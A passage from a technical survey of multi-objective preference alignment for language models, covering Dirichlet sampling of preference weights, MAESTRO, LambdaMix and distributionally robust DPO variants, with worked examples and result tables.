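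Other methods skip the fitting step. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* gives the user's past choices to a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and has it predict the next choice. The paper proves that a simplified version, which averages the choices and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix, gets some users wrong even with unlimited examples, because the average levels off as preferences get stronger. For example, if two responses differ in a single feature and the matrix is right for a user whose preference has strength 1, it predicts that a user with strength 4 will choose the favoured response 89% of the time, when the true figure is 98%. With several objectives, such errors can distort the trade-off between them.

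The paper says adaptation from choices alone is impossible, but its proof covers only this one-layer model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a choice directly give the strength of the preference, so a method that fits weights by maximum likelihood, as LoRe does, can recover them from enough varied choices. The paper instead records how long the user took to choose, since quick decisions tend to go with strong preferences. Adding response times removed the error in theory and improved predictions on synthetic and real decision data.

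Extra data doesn't help when the learned functions can't express what a user wants. LoRe's weights are never negative, so a user's score for any response is a weighted average of the functions' scores. If every function scores summary X above summary Y, the model predicts that every user prefers X. Suppose again that the functions reward detail and brevity, and that a drama student wants summaries that quote the verse. If the version without quotations scores slightly higher on both functions, the fitted model always predicts that the student will choose it. Each time the student chooses the quoted version, the choice contradicts the model, and fitting can only find the least bad weights. Similarly, if the two functions reward helpfulness and verbosity, the theatregoer, who needs a negative weight on verbosity, gets a weight of zero at best. Allowing negative weights would solve the theatregoer's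 problem but not the student's, because neither of the student's functions rewards quotation.

To detect a missing function, a developer can fit the weights to some of the user's choices and predict the rest, then repeat this with more choices. If accuracy levels off well below what it reaches for training users, and the errors have something in common, such as involving quotations, a function is probably missing. The developer then has to collect comparisons from people who share that taste and retrain the functions on this data.

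## Choosing which preferences to train on

If the scorer is reliable in the weak directions and the diagnostic tests suggest that training sampled those directions too rarely, the developer can change which preferences to train on. Training a preference-conditioned model pairs each prompt, or each batch of prompts, with randomly drawn weights, and the distribution of those weights determines how much the model trains on each user's trade-off.

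### How the draw decides which users the model serves

Many methods draw weights from a Dirichlet distribution, so the weights are never negative and sum to one. The distribution has one positive parameter per objective. With two objectives and both parameters at 1, written (1, 1), every mixture is equally likely. Larger equal parameters concentrate the draws around (0.5, 0.5), and smaller ones push them towards the extremes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the table, a draw is near an extreme if one weight is above 0.9, and balanced if both are between 0.4 and 0.6.

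| Parameters | Draws near an extreme | Balanced draws |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 57% | 9% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 41% | 13% |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 30% | 16% |
| (1, 1) | 20% | 20% |
| (5, 5) | 0.2% | 47% |

In an update on 64 prompts with one draw of weights per prompt, about 26 prompts get weights near an extreme under (0.5, 0.5), and about 13 do under (1, 1). Under (5, 5), only about one prompt in every nine updates does. A user who cares only about helpfulness then gets a model with almost no training on that preference, even though the developer could truthfully say that training covered every mixture.

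In theory, the way preference weights are sampled for training need not matter. As Lee and colleagues note, a model that gave the best response for every set of weights would also have the best average performance under any distribution of weights. Real models fall short of this because they use the same parameters for every set of weights and training stops after a few passes through the data. Sets of weights that are sampled often therefore shape the parameters more than rare ones do.

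Sampling preference weights uniformly produces fewer extreme preferences as the number of objectives grows. If the weights for k objectives come from a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter at 1, all mixtures are equally likely, and the chance that some weight exceeds 0.9 is k × 0.1^(k−1). That is 20% for two objectives, 3% for three and 0.05% for five. With five objectives, only one draw in 2,000 on average represents users who care almost exclusively about one quality.

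### How sensitive models are to a fixed distribution

*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MO-ODPO, which trains on pairs of responses ranked by weighted score. Each step draws weights from a Dirichlet distribution, rounds them to one decimal place and adds them to the start of the prompt, but does not give them to the reward models. If the weights are rounded to the nearest tenth, then with Dirichlet parameters (1, 1) each extreme, with all the weight on one objective, gets 5% of the draws and each of the nine other mixtures gets 10%.

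They trained small PaLM 2 models on two tasks, and the best parameters differed between them. For helpfulness against harmlessness on HH-RLHF, the best value was 1.0 for both parameters. With lower values, the model could write helpful responses or harmless ones but could not balance the two. The other task was summarizing Reddit posts, with one scorer for quality and one for factual accuracy. There the best value was 0.7, and higher values made the model write much the same summary for every mixture.

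The difference is plausibly due to what the starting model already does. An instruction-tuned model can easily refuse a risky question or answer it in full, but it has to learn to give a careful answer that is still useful, and that takes balanced draws. A summarizer that starts out writing medium-length summaries needs extreme draws to learn to write shorter or longer ones.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that a suitable distribution avoids both kinds of collapse. Finding one takes a training run for each candidate parameter value on each new task, and even the best value tried may not prevent collapse. Lee and colleagues tried 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 in their own version of MO-ODPO and kept the best, but still saw collapse.

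Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) found in *Conditional Language Policy* that the sensitivity depends on how the model receives the weights. They compared two designs on T5 models, mostly with 60 to 770 million parameters, that summarized news articles. One design puts the weights in the prompt and repeats each number five times, because repetition helped the model respond to it. The other keeps a separate copy of some of the model's parameters for each objective and uses the weights to take a weighted average of the copies. Training updates all the copies together under randomly drawn weights.

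Changing the Dirichlet parameters from 1.0 to 0.3 had little effect on the averaged-copies design, but the prompt-based design was sensitive to the choice. The prompt-based design also needed more training, becoming steerable after about 60,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for averaged copies. It needed a larger model too. In one experiment, its scores collapsed to a single point on the smallest model but spread out much better on the largest.

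In a further test, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Reddit posts, drawing the objective weights from distributions with parameters of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. Lower values tended to widen the range of trade-offs but could slightly reduce quality along the front. They call the 0.3 distribution "more narrow", although its draws are the most extreme of the three. They recommend 1.0 for every objective as a default and warn that large values can easily make a model ignore the weights.

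That warning follows from how the copies are trained. Each update changes an objective's copy in proportion to that objective's weight. At (1, 0) only the first copy changes, and at (0.5, 0.5) both change by the same amount. The copies start out identical, so if training used only (0.5, 0.5), they would stay identical and changing the weights later would have no effect. If training used only the two extremes, and the copies covered all of the model's parameters, each copy would become a separate single-objective model, and no mixture of the two would have been trained on. The Dirichlet parameters determine where training falls between these two failures.

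The other common designs also fix in advance how they sample preference weights. *Panacea* (2024) adds a small set of parameters to each layer, made up of a few directions of change and a strength for each. Some of those strengths are the user's weights multiplied by a learned scaling factor. *Panacea* draws extra weights at the extremes, which makes up for how rarely they come up when there are many objectives, but the developer still has to decide in advance how many to add. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) draws its weights from a Dirichlet distribution with preset parameters.

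### MAESTRO: moving the draws during training

Lee and colleagues designed MAESTRO to adjust the distribution as the model learns. Its training objective is

max over θ, min over α, of the average of J_w(θ) with w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

Here θ is the model's parameters, α is the Dirichlet parameters, and J_w(θ) is the model's average weighted score when the prompt states the weights w. The inner minimization searches for the distribution under which the current model scores worst, and the outer maximization improves the model's score under that distribution.

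A Dirichlet distribution spreads the training draws over a neighbourhood of mixtures. Training on the single worst mixture would be simpler, but only improvements at that mixture would count, and the target would jump whenever another mixture became the worst. The developer also limits each Dirichlet parameter to between 0.001 and 100. With two objectives and these limits, the average score under the worst allowed distribution is at most 0.14 × L above the score at the single worst mixture, where L is the steepest rate at which the weighted score changes with the weights.

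Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw weights from the current distribution for 8 prompts, generate a response to each, and score it on every objective.
2. Turn the scores into one number per response, R, which says how well the model did for the stated weights.
3. Move the Dirichlet parameters towards mixtures with a low R.
4. Draw weights for 64 new prompts from the updated distribution, generate and score responses, and update the model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

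Step 3 changes each parameter by multiplication, so it always stays positive:

α_i ← α_i × exp(−η × g_i)

g_i = average over the 8 responses of (R − b) × (ln w_i − ψ(α_i) + ψ(sum of all α))

The step size η is 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three, b is the batch's average R, and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the log-gamma function. The second bracket is positive for draws that would become more likely if α_i were larger. If such draws have below-average R, g_i is negative and α_i rises.

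Training starts with every parameter at 1. For two objectives the second bracket is then simply ln w_i + 1. Take a batch of four draws, with invented values of R:

| Weights | R, balanced mixtures worst | R, first extreme worst |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In the first case, both g values are about −0.049, and the parameters move from (1, 1) to (1.005, 1.005), which makes balanced draws slightly more common. In the second, the parameters move to (1.011, 0.989), which favours mixtures with a high first weight. Each step is tiny, but one pass through the roughly 30,000 training prompts in BeaverTails takes about 470 steps.

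### The rank-based score

Using the raw weighted score as R would let the objective with the widest spread of scores dominate. If helpfulness scores in a batch differ by up to 6 points and humour scores by up to 1, the distribution would mostly depend on helpfulness. Step 2 therefore compares each response with the other seven on each objective separately and converts each difference in score into a win probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. Averaging these probabilities over the seven comparisons gives each response a value between 0 and 1 on every objective. R is the sum of these averages, weighted by the stated preference. The model still trains on the raw weighted score.

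The rank-based score is convenient but probably not the source of MAESTRO's advantage. When Lee and colleagues instead rescaled each objective by its known minimum and maximum, the fronts hardly changed. Making the comparisons sharper or softer also made little difference. Lee and colleagues call the update a heuristic because the ranks depend on which other mixtures are in the batch, so the update does not exactly follow the gradient of the stated objective.

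### Results on Llama 2

Lee and colleagues tried three fixed ways of drawing mixtures on HH-RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model: (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (5, 5). For harmlessness against helpfulness, (5, 5) was the best of the three, and MAESTRO covered the same range of trade-offs with a better score at every point. For humour against helpfulness, (5, 5) was the worst, and MAESTRO's lead was much larger. Gupta and colleagues also found on this dataset that drawing too few balanced mixtures hurt the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

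The comparison with other methods used BeaverTails, with 11 test mixtures in steps of 0.1 and five training runs per method. Bone Soups, the new method, trains one model per objective on skewed mixtures and then merges the models.

| Method | Mixtures in training | Lowest weighted score, harmless–helpful | Lowest weighted score, humour–helpful | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume, humour–helpful |
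|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | The two extremes | 0.29 | 0.35 | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| Bone Soups | (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) | 0.41 | 0.67 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Rewards-in-Context | Score combinations in the data | 0.02 | −0.05 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| Panacea | All, extremes more often | 0.32 | 0.20 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| MAESTRO | All, shifting during training | 0.76 | 1.08 | 10.6 | 8.9 |

Although MAESTRO trains for the worst case, it also had the highest average weighted score on both pairs. For harmlessness against helpfulness, it averaged 1.32, and the next best method averaged 1.12. On summaries of Reddit posts, MAESTRO had no clear advantage. Its hypervolume was 1.48 and Bone Soups' was 1.47, a difference within the variation between runs, and MAESTRO's lowest weighted score ranked fourth of the five methods. The two objectives in that task barely conflict, so there is little trade-off for any method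 to trace.

MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours to train, about as much as one of the 11 separate models, which took 101.94 GPU hours in total. The other methods in the table took between 18.5 and 20.4 hours. As the number of mixtures grows, training a single model saves more time over training separate ones, but the risk that it performs poorly on some mixtures also grows.

The separate models would also have been the natural reference for measuring shortfalls, but Lee and colleagues plot them and leave them out of the numerical results. Readers can see that the fronts are close but can't calculate the shortfall at each mixture.

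### The lowest score may not be the largest shortfall

MAESTRO samples more often from preference weights where the model scores low, but a low score can mean that the trade-off is hard for any model. For a fixed set of achievable responses, each response's weighted score is linear in the weights. The best achievable score is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. Its highest value is always at an extreme, where all the weight is on one objective, and it usually dips in between when the objectives conflict. Even a perfect model would then usually score lowest on balanced mixtures.

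Lee and colleagues found this pattern on BeaverTails, where weighted scores at the two extremes were far above those near the middle. They take it as evidence that the method concentrates on real conflicts between objectives. It could equally send draws to mixtures where the model has nothing left to learn, as in this invented example:

| Weights | Model's score | Best achievable | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
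| (1, 0) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |

The update makes balanced draws more frequent, although only the user at (1, 0) could get better responses. It draws (1, 0) more often only if the model scores below 0.8 there. The proof that a worst-case objective protects a hard region is limited in the same way, because it assumes that the model scores no higher in that region than elsewhere.

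The developer could instead make the draws follow the shortfall by subtracting a reference score for each mixture before comparing responses. Training a separate model for every mixture would provide that reference, but would take more than ten times as much compute as MAESTRO. Using less compute, the developer could estimate the best achievable score at a few mixtures from the best of many samples, and repeat the estimate a few times during training. As described earlier, this estimate is too low wherever the model rarely produces a good response.

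MAESTRO matched or beat every fixed distribution in the comparison, which suggests that low scores were a useful guide to which preferences to train on in these tasks. The results don't show whether it won by changing the distribution during training or by ending up with a better one. All three fixed distributions gave both objectives the same parameter, so none favoured one objective over the other. A fourth fixed run using MAESTRO's final parameters would separate the two explanations. If that run did as well as MAESTRO, a developer could find a good distribution once and reuse it.

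The Dirichlet family also limits how the draws can be distributed. With two objectives, it can peak at one point, concentrate at one or both extremes, or spread evenly, but it can't have separate peaks at 0.25 and 0.75. If a model does poorly at those two mixtures and well at (0.5, 0.5), any Dirichlet distribution that covers both also puts draws in the middle or at the extremes.

### Under-trained preferences and preferences beyond the range

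All 11 test mixtures lie between (0, 1) and (1, 0), and a Dirichlet distribution with positive parameters can produce weights arbitrarily close to any of them. MAESTRO's results are therefore evidence about preferences that training would otherwise have neglected, but not about preferences outside the training range. For example, the method can't sample the theatregoer's direction, (0.8, −0.6), because Dirichlet weights are never negative. Training could include that user's preference only if brevity had its own scorer.

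Testing extrapolation requires keeping part of the range of weights out of training. The developer could discard every draw with a harmlessness weight above 0.7, train as usual, and test at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The adaptive update would probably help little, because it can only raise the frequency of mixtures it is allowed to draw.

Lee and colleagues come closest to testing new preferences in the transfer experiment described earlier, where changing the text in front of the prompt was enough to move a trained model to another objective pair. The new objective was somewhat familiar, though. The text described humour as keeping the response brief and casual and helpfulness as thorough and detailed, and the humour scorer rewards brief, casual replies. A model that had learned to follow descriptions of length and tone could do well on this pair without any grasp of humour. An objective whose description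 reveals less about what the scorer rewards, such as agreement with a particular style guide, would be a stricter test.

### Other designs for weights that training did not use

The simplest alternative to drawing preference mixtures at random is to train on a fixed grid, such as the 11 mixtures that He and colleagues used for Multi-Objective Control. They also added a constraint that ties the scores to the stated weights. With a grid, the model is sure to train on every chosen mixture, but the grid soon becomes too large as the number of objectives grows.

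LambdaMix, by Karouzos and Aletras, mixes one set of extra parameters per objective in the stated proportions and uses those proportions as weights in the score that training maximizes. The weights sampled during training start at (0.5, 0.5) and spread outwards on a schedule that the developer fixes in advance, so the model learns balanced responses before specialized ones. In an ablation on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, varying both the parameters and the weighted score gave a wider range of trade-offs than varying either one alone.

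This design has an advantage at weights between those used in training. For example, a weight of 0.37 gives parameters partway between those for 0.3 and 0.4, so the model's word probabilities change gradually as the weight changes. A model that receives "37%" in its prompt may instead treat it as an unfamiliar label.

With the 9-billion-parameter model, changing the weights moved LambdaMix's average helpfulness and harmlessness scores by 1.93 and 1.98 points, compared with 0.30 and 0.38 for a model that received the weights in its prompt. Between neighbouring weights, LambdaMix's scores moved the wrong way once in total, compared with five times for the prompted model. On a 4-billion-parameter model, LambdaMix had a smaller advantage over Multi-Objective Control, with scores moving by 0.79 and 0.32 points compared with 0.58 and 0.30.

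LambdaMix's wide range doesn't seem to come merely from bad responses at the extremes. On the 9-billion-parameter model and a 27-billion-parameter one, which is larger than most models in this field's experiments, every setting of every baseline was worse on both objectives than some LambdaMix setting. On a fourth model, Olmo 3 7B, one competing method covered a larger area than LambdaMix. As with MAESTRO, all the test weights were between 0 and 1. The formula would accept weights such as (1.2, −0.2), but the experiments didn't test the quality of the responses those weights would produce.

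A developer can also narrow the range by leaving out objectives that don't need their own control. For example, Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer can share one setting. Dropping correctness from a model with three objectives cuts the number of mixtures in steps of 0.1 from 66 to 11. Under uniform sampling, it also raises the share of draws near an extreme from 3% to 20%. Since Tsoi and Dönmez's measurements failed on UltraFeedback, a developer should first confirm the choice with models trained on each objective alone.

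## Training against worst-case shifts in the preference data

MAESTRO changes which stated weights a model trains on, but many models don't take stated weights as input. Developers train these models on one set of comparisons, usually with DPO, and the comparisons imply a single trade-off. If the annotators favoured long, thorough summaries, the model writes them for everyone, including the theatregoer.

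Users' preferences may differ from those of the annotators. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives three reasons: annotators differ from one another, the selection of data can be biased, and preferences drift over time. Developers rarely have comparisons from future users, so distributionally robust training optimizes the model's worst-case performance over all data distributions within some distance of the training data.

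### The worst case within a fixed distance

A data point consists of a prompt, two responses and the annotator's choice. DPO's loss on it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model implies for the recorded choice. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, and one of 20% gives 1.61. Ordinary DPO minimizes the average loss over the dataset. The robust version solves

min over θ, max over P within distance ρ of the dataset, of the average loss under P

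where θ is the model's parameters and P is a distribution over data points. The developer picks the radius ρ, and a radius of 0 gives ordinary DPO. MAESTRO searches for the worst distribution of preference weights, whereas this search covers the comparisons themselves.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) develops two ways to train against worst-case shifts in the preference data, which differ in how they measure the size of a shift.

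### Kullback-Leibler DPO: more weight on high-loss examples

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the share p_i that a distribution gives to each data point with its share q_i in the dataset. It is the sum of p_i × ln(p_i / q_i), which is 0 when the shares are equal and grows as they move apart.

To find the worst case, maximize the sum of p_i × l_i, where l_i is the loss on data point i, while keeping the divergence at or below ρ and the shares adding up to one. With a multiplier λ for the first constraint and μ for the second, setting the derivative for each p_i to zero gives

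l_i − λ × (ln(p_i / q_i) + 1) − μ = 0

p_i = q_i × exp((l_i − μ − λ) / λ)

Since λ and μ are the same for every data point, each share is proportional to q_i × exp(l_i / λ). Finding the λ that matches a given ρ at every training step would be slow, so Xu and colleagues set λ to a fixed temperature, τ, and calculate the weights within each training batch. A lower temperature corresponds to a larger radius.

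The table applies the formula to three data points:

| | Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Weight in ordinary DPO | Weight at τ = 5 | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.11 | 33% | 29% | 14% | 4% |
| B | 60% | 0.51 | 33% | 32% | 21% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 1.61 | 33% | 39% | 64% | 86% |
| Weighted loss | | | 0.74 | 0.82 | 1.16 | 1.44 |
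| Divergence from the dataset | | | 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.61 |

At τ = 1, the exponentials of the three losses are 1.11, 1.67 and 5.00. They add up to 7.78, so C gets 5.00 / 7.78, or 64%, of the weight.

In their Llama experiments, Xu and colleagues used temperatures between 0.005 and 0.1, which would leave A and B with almost no weight. But they also set DPO's β to 0.01, which keeps the predictions near 50% and the losses near 0.69. Two data points whose log-probability ratios differ by 1 then differ in loss by only about 0.005. At τ = 0.005, one therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight of the other.

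The formula gives data point C the same weight whether it comes from a person with an unusual but genuine preference or from an annotator who clicked the wrong button.

### Wasserstein DPO: a penalty on sharp changes in the loss

The Kullback-Leibler form can only reweight existing data points. The Wasserstein distance measures how far data points have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. The worst case under this distance can therefore include points that are not in the dataset but resemble those that are.

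Suppose data point i moves by a small vector d_i. Its loss rises by about g_i · d_i, where g_i is the gradient, which shows how the loss changes as the data point changes. The root mean square length of the moves can be at most ρ. The most harmful moves follow the gradients and are longest where the gradients are steepest, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives the resulting rise in the average loss:

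robust loss ≈ DPO loss + ρ × √(average of |g_i|²)

If the gradients at three data points have lengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0, their root mean square is 1.18, and with ρ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 1.18 = 0.12. Nearly all of it comes from the third data point, so training mainly makes the loss flatter there.

Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so Xu and colleagues take the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the vectors into which a model converts tokens. They also drop the square root, because each processor handles too few examples to estimate it reliably. They justify this by saying that the result is an upper bound on the original term, but that holds only when the average squared length of the gradient is above 1.

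Because the embeddings don't contain the annotator's choice, in practice the penalty prepares the model for slightly different texts but not for users who would have picked the other response.

### Tests on mixtures of two emotions

Xu and colleagues first tested both forms on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with a dataset of short texts labelled by emotion. They trained a reward model to score five emotions and had GPT-2 write two completions for the first four tokens of each text. They then used the Bradley-Terry model to choose the preferred completion, based on a mixture of the scores with a weight of 0.1 on anger and 0.9 on fear. Finally, they scored the trained models on mixtures with increasing weight on anger.

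DPO scored highest near the training mixture and much lower as the weight moved towards anger. Both robust models' scores stayed fairly steady and were higher than DPO's away from the training mixture. The same happened when the two scores were multiplied instead of added.

The robust models never trained on anger-heavy comparisons, so their steady scores probably come from favoring fear less strongly. The experiment does not measure the transfer gap, because it has no reference models trained on the test mixtures.

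### Tests on unseen objectives

For the second experiment, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on prompts from HelpSteer2. ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs, scored two responses to each prompt, and an equal mixture of two of those outputs determined which one was preferred. They repeated this for three pairs of outputs and tested each model on HelpSteer's helpfulness, correctness and coherence, UltraFeedback's honesty, and ArmoRM's overall score.

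| Objectives in training | Test objectives absent from training |
|---|---|
| UltraFeedback truthfulness, HelpSteer complexity | All five |
| UltraFeedback helpfulness, HelpSteer coherence | Four |
| HelpSteer correctness, HelpSteer helpfulness | Three |

Both robust forms beat DPO on all five objectives, whichever pair they were trained on. The paper describes three of the five objectives as unseen, but that is strictly true only for the last pair.

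The result is consistent, but it is limited evidence of transfer. With the last pair, the robust models also led on the two objectives they were trained on, so part of their advantage is a general improvement. The unseen objectives may also be close to the trained ones, as helpfulness and correctness are in HelpSteer. And ArmoRM supplied both the training preferences and the test scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains would hold under another scorer.

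### Leaderboard tests measure ability more than preference

In the third experiment, Xu and colleagues had models write ten responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt, then paired the responses with the highest and lowest overall ArmoRM scores for training. They tested the trained models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six standard tests. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they compared DPO with only the Kullback-Leibler form, because the Wasserstein form needs two gradient calculations per step.

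| Test | DPO | Kullback-Leibler, τ = 0.005 | Kullback-Leibler, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Mixed hard reasoning | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Multistep reasoning | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

At τ = 0.01, most of the drop in multistep reasoning scores came from questions about where objects are (0.40 to 0.26) and about assigning people to teams (0.35 to 0.28).

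These tests use questions with right answers or instructions that a program can check. The teacher and the theatregoer want different summaries, but they need the same solution to an equation. The results therefore show how well each training method preserved the model's abilities when the task changed from chat to exam questions, but not how well the model would serve users with other tastes.

DPO's score of 0.03 in mathematics also suggests a weak baseline. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained the same base model with plain DPO on different data. Their model scored about 0.20 in mathematics and 0.75 in following instructions, close to the robust model's scores in the table.

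### Slower convergence and the need for coverage

The proven bound on estimation error shrinks more slowly with data for robust training than for ordinary DPO. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the robust forms' estimated parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. For ordinary DPO the rate is n^(−1/2). With 16 times as much data, the upper bound on the error falls by half for the robust forms and by three quarters for DPO.

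The slower rate comes from how the proof bounds the parameter error. The gap between the robust loss on the dataset and on the full population shrinks like n^(−1/2). Because the loss is curved around its minimum, this gap limits the square of the parameter error, so the bound on the error itself shrinks like n^(−1/4). The proof for ordinary DPO avoids this step by working directly with the gradient, but that approach fails for a worst-case loss. Whether a better proof could match the rate for ordinary DPO is an open question. Both results cover a simplified model, equivalent to training only the last layer.

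The curvature depends on the assumption that the dataset contains pairs that differ along every feature that matters. If the two summaries in every pair quote the verse equally often, the comparisons contain no information about whether people like quotations. Formally, if ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the features of the two responses in a comparison, every eigenvalue of the average of (ψ₁ − ψ₂)(ψ₁ − ψ₂)ᵀ must be at least some positive number under every distribution in the set.

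Even when the features vary, the Kullback-Leibler form needs some examples of the minority's choices. Suppose 10% of comparisons come from people who prefer short summaries. The worst case can raise their share to about 26% with a radius of 0.1, and to half with a radius of 0.51. If none of the comparisons came from such people, their share would stay at 0 for any radius, because the formula multiplies the original share.

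### Allowing only the choices to shift

A worst case over whole data points can also put weight on prompts and responses that will almost never come up in use. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that this makes training too cautious. They point out that developers know their prompts and responses fairly well, but people's choices remain noisy however much data developers collect.

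The DPO-PRO method changes only the probability that people prefer the first response. If that probability is q in the data, the worst case is the value within √(ρ × q(1 − q)) of q that gives the model the highest loss. With ρ = 0.1 and a model that favours the first response, a q of 0.70 drops to 0.56 and a q of 0.95 drops to 0.88. Training therefore penalizes a confident model most where people disagree. The method needs an estimate of q, such as the votes of several annotators. With a single yes-or-no label per pair, it is identical to ordinary DPO.

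In one test, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote reward functions for allocating health workers' phone calls, and GPT-4o-mini judged the results. With clean training labels, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. When the researchers mixed each label's probability with 30% of its opposite, DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO won 63.9%. Training against a shift that doesn't happen can therefore worsen results, though the loss was much smaller on UltraFeedback, where the two methods were within about four points of each other with clean labels.

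### Group-robust preference optimization

If developers know which group each annotator belongs to, they can define the worst case by group. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu et al., 2024) minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss over all comparisons. It also adds the group's name to the prompt, so the model can respond differently to different groups.

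Training keeps one weight per group. Each step samples a comparison and multiplies its group's weight by the exponential of the scaled loss, which is the loss times a step size, divided by the group's share of the data. The weights are then rescaled to sum to one, and the model's update is proportional to the group's weight. Groups with a history of high losses gain influence, and dividing by the group's share keeps small groups from being disadvantaged by their size.

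Scaling by group size would be enough if groups differed only in size. In simulations with two equally large groups, where one group's responses were harder to learn from, scaling alone had no effect, but the adaptive weights lowered the worst group's loss.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 data points per country. For each question, they used the country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a random other answer as the rejected one. Over five training runs, the group-robust version had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than the ordinary one. The two groups whose weights increased had the lowest accuracy before preference training.

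The guarantee covers any mixture of the five countries, but not a sixth country with different opinions. Ramesh and colleagues add that the method has little advantage when groups are balanced and about equally hard to learn, and that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance.

### TPO: groups, prompts and choices at once

Jian and Yang's method, TPO, allows for three shifts, each limited by its own radius: the groups' proportions can change, prompts can move slightly within a group, and people can reverse some choices. At each training step, the method moves the prompt embeddings in the direction that raises the loss, increases the weights of the groups with high losses, and then updates the model.

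The radius for choices, r, is the largest share of choices that could be reversed, and it sets how confident the model should become. Jian and Yang show that the best log-odds for the recorded choice are ln((1 − r) / r), which means a predicted probability of 1 − r. At r = 0.1 the model should stop at 90%, and at r = 0.5 or more it should not favour either response. Ordinary DPO has no such limit, because its loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the recorded choice. A model that takes no stated direction therefore becomes robust to reversed choices by committing less strongly to the majority's taste, which gives the theatregoer a compromise.

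Jian and Yang tested TPO on the same emotion dataset. They trained with a weight of 0.2 on anger and 0.8 on fear, and reversed the two weights for one test. The results below are the percentage of response pairs that each model ranked in the same order as the scorer, averaged over three training runs.

| Model and test | DPO | Wasserstein DPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, training mixture | 86.87 | 84.87 | 86.95 |
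| Qwen2.5-0.5B, reversed mixture | 82.93 | 84.01 | 85.44 |
| Drop | 3.94 | 0.86 | 1.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, training mixture | 88.75 | 87.53 | 90.57 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, reversed mixture | 86.91 | 85.28 | 88.25 |
| Drop | 1.84 | 2.25 | 2.32 |

TPO had the highest accuracy in all four tests, but its transfer gap was not always smaller than DPO's. On the Qwen model, both robust methods lost less accuracy than DPO when the mixture changed. On the Llama model they lost slightly more, and TPO already led at the training mixture. Wasserstein DPO was less accurate than plain DPO on the Llama model even after the shift, which contrasts with Xu and colleagues' results on GPT-2.

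The shift seems mild. A model trained towards fear still ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when anger had most of the weight, so the two mixtures probably agree on most pairs. The test also measures only how models rank existing responses.

Jian and Yang had no real groups for this dataset, so they made six by clustering the prompts and responses. When they changed the group proportions, the prompts and the mixture at the same time, TPO beat DPO by 2.65 points on the Qwen model and 0.87 on the Llama model. TPO's proven convergence rate is again n^(−1/4), where n is now the size of the smallest group, and the proof needs a similar coverage assumption.

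### Calibration-based reweighting for synthetic data

When models write some of the responses in a dataset, a response may have a high loss only because it has odd features that people wouldn't want. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, treat such a dataset as a mixture of responses that people prefer and responses from other sources. They train classifiers to estimate how likely each response is to come from the preferred part. They then multiply each data point's loss by a calibration factor based on these estimates before applying the Kullback-Leibler weighting.

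Suppose data points A and B from the earlier example have a factor of 1 and C has a factor of 0.2. The factor reduces C's loss from 1.61 to 0.32, and C's weight at τ = 1 falls from 64% to 33%. The factor also scales the gradient, so C's effect on the model's update is about 7%.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B on dialogue and summarization data, after adding two responses from another model to each pair. The table shows the percentage of cases where GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the dataset's preferred response. The rows are three existing methods that learn from more than two responses at a time.

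| Method and task | Ordinary training | Worst case only | Calibration only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, dialogue | 75.0 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 78.0 |
| RRHF, dialogue | 76.5 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 79.8 |
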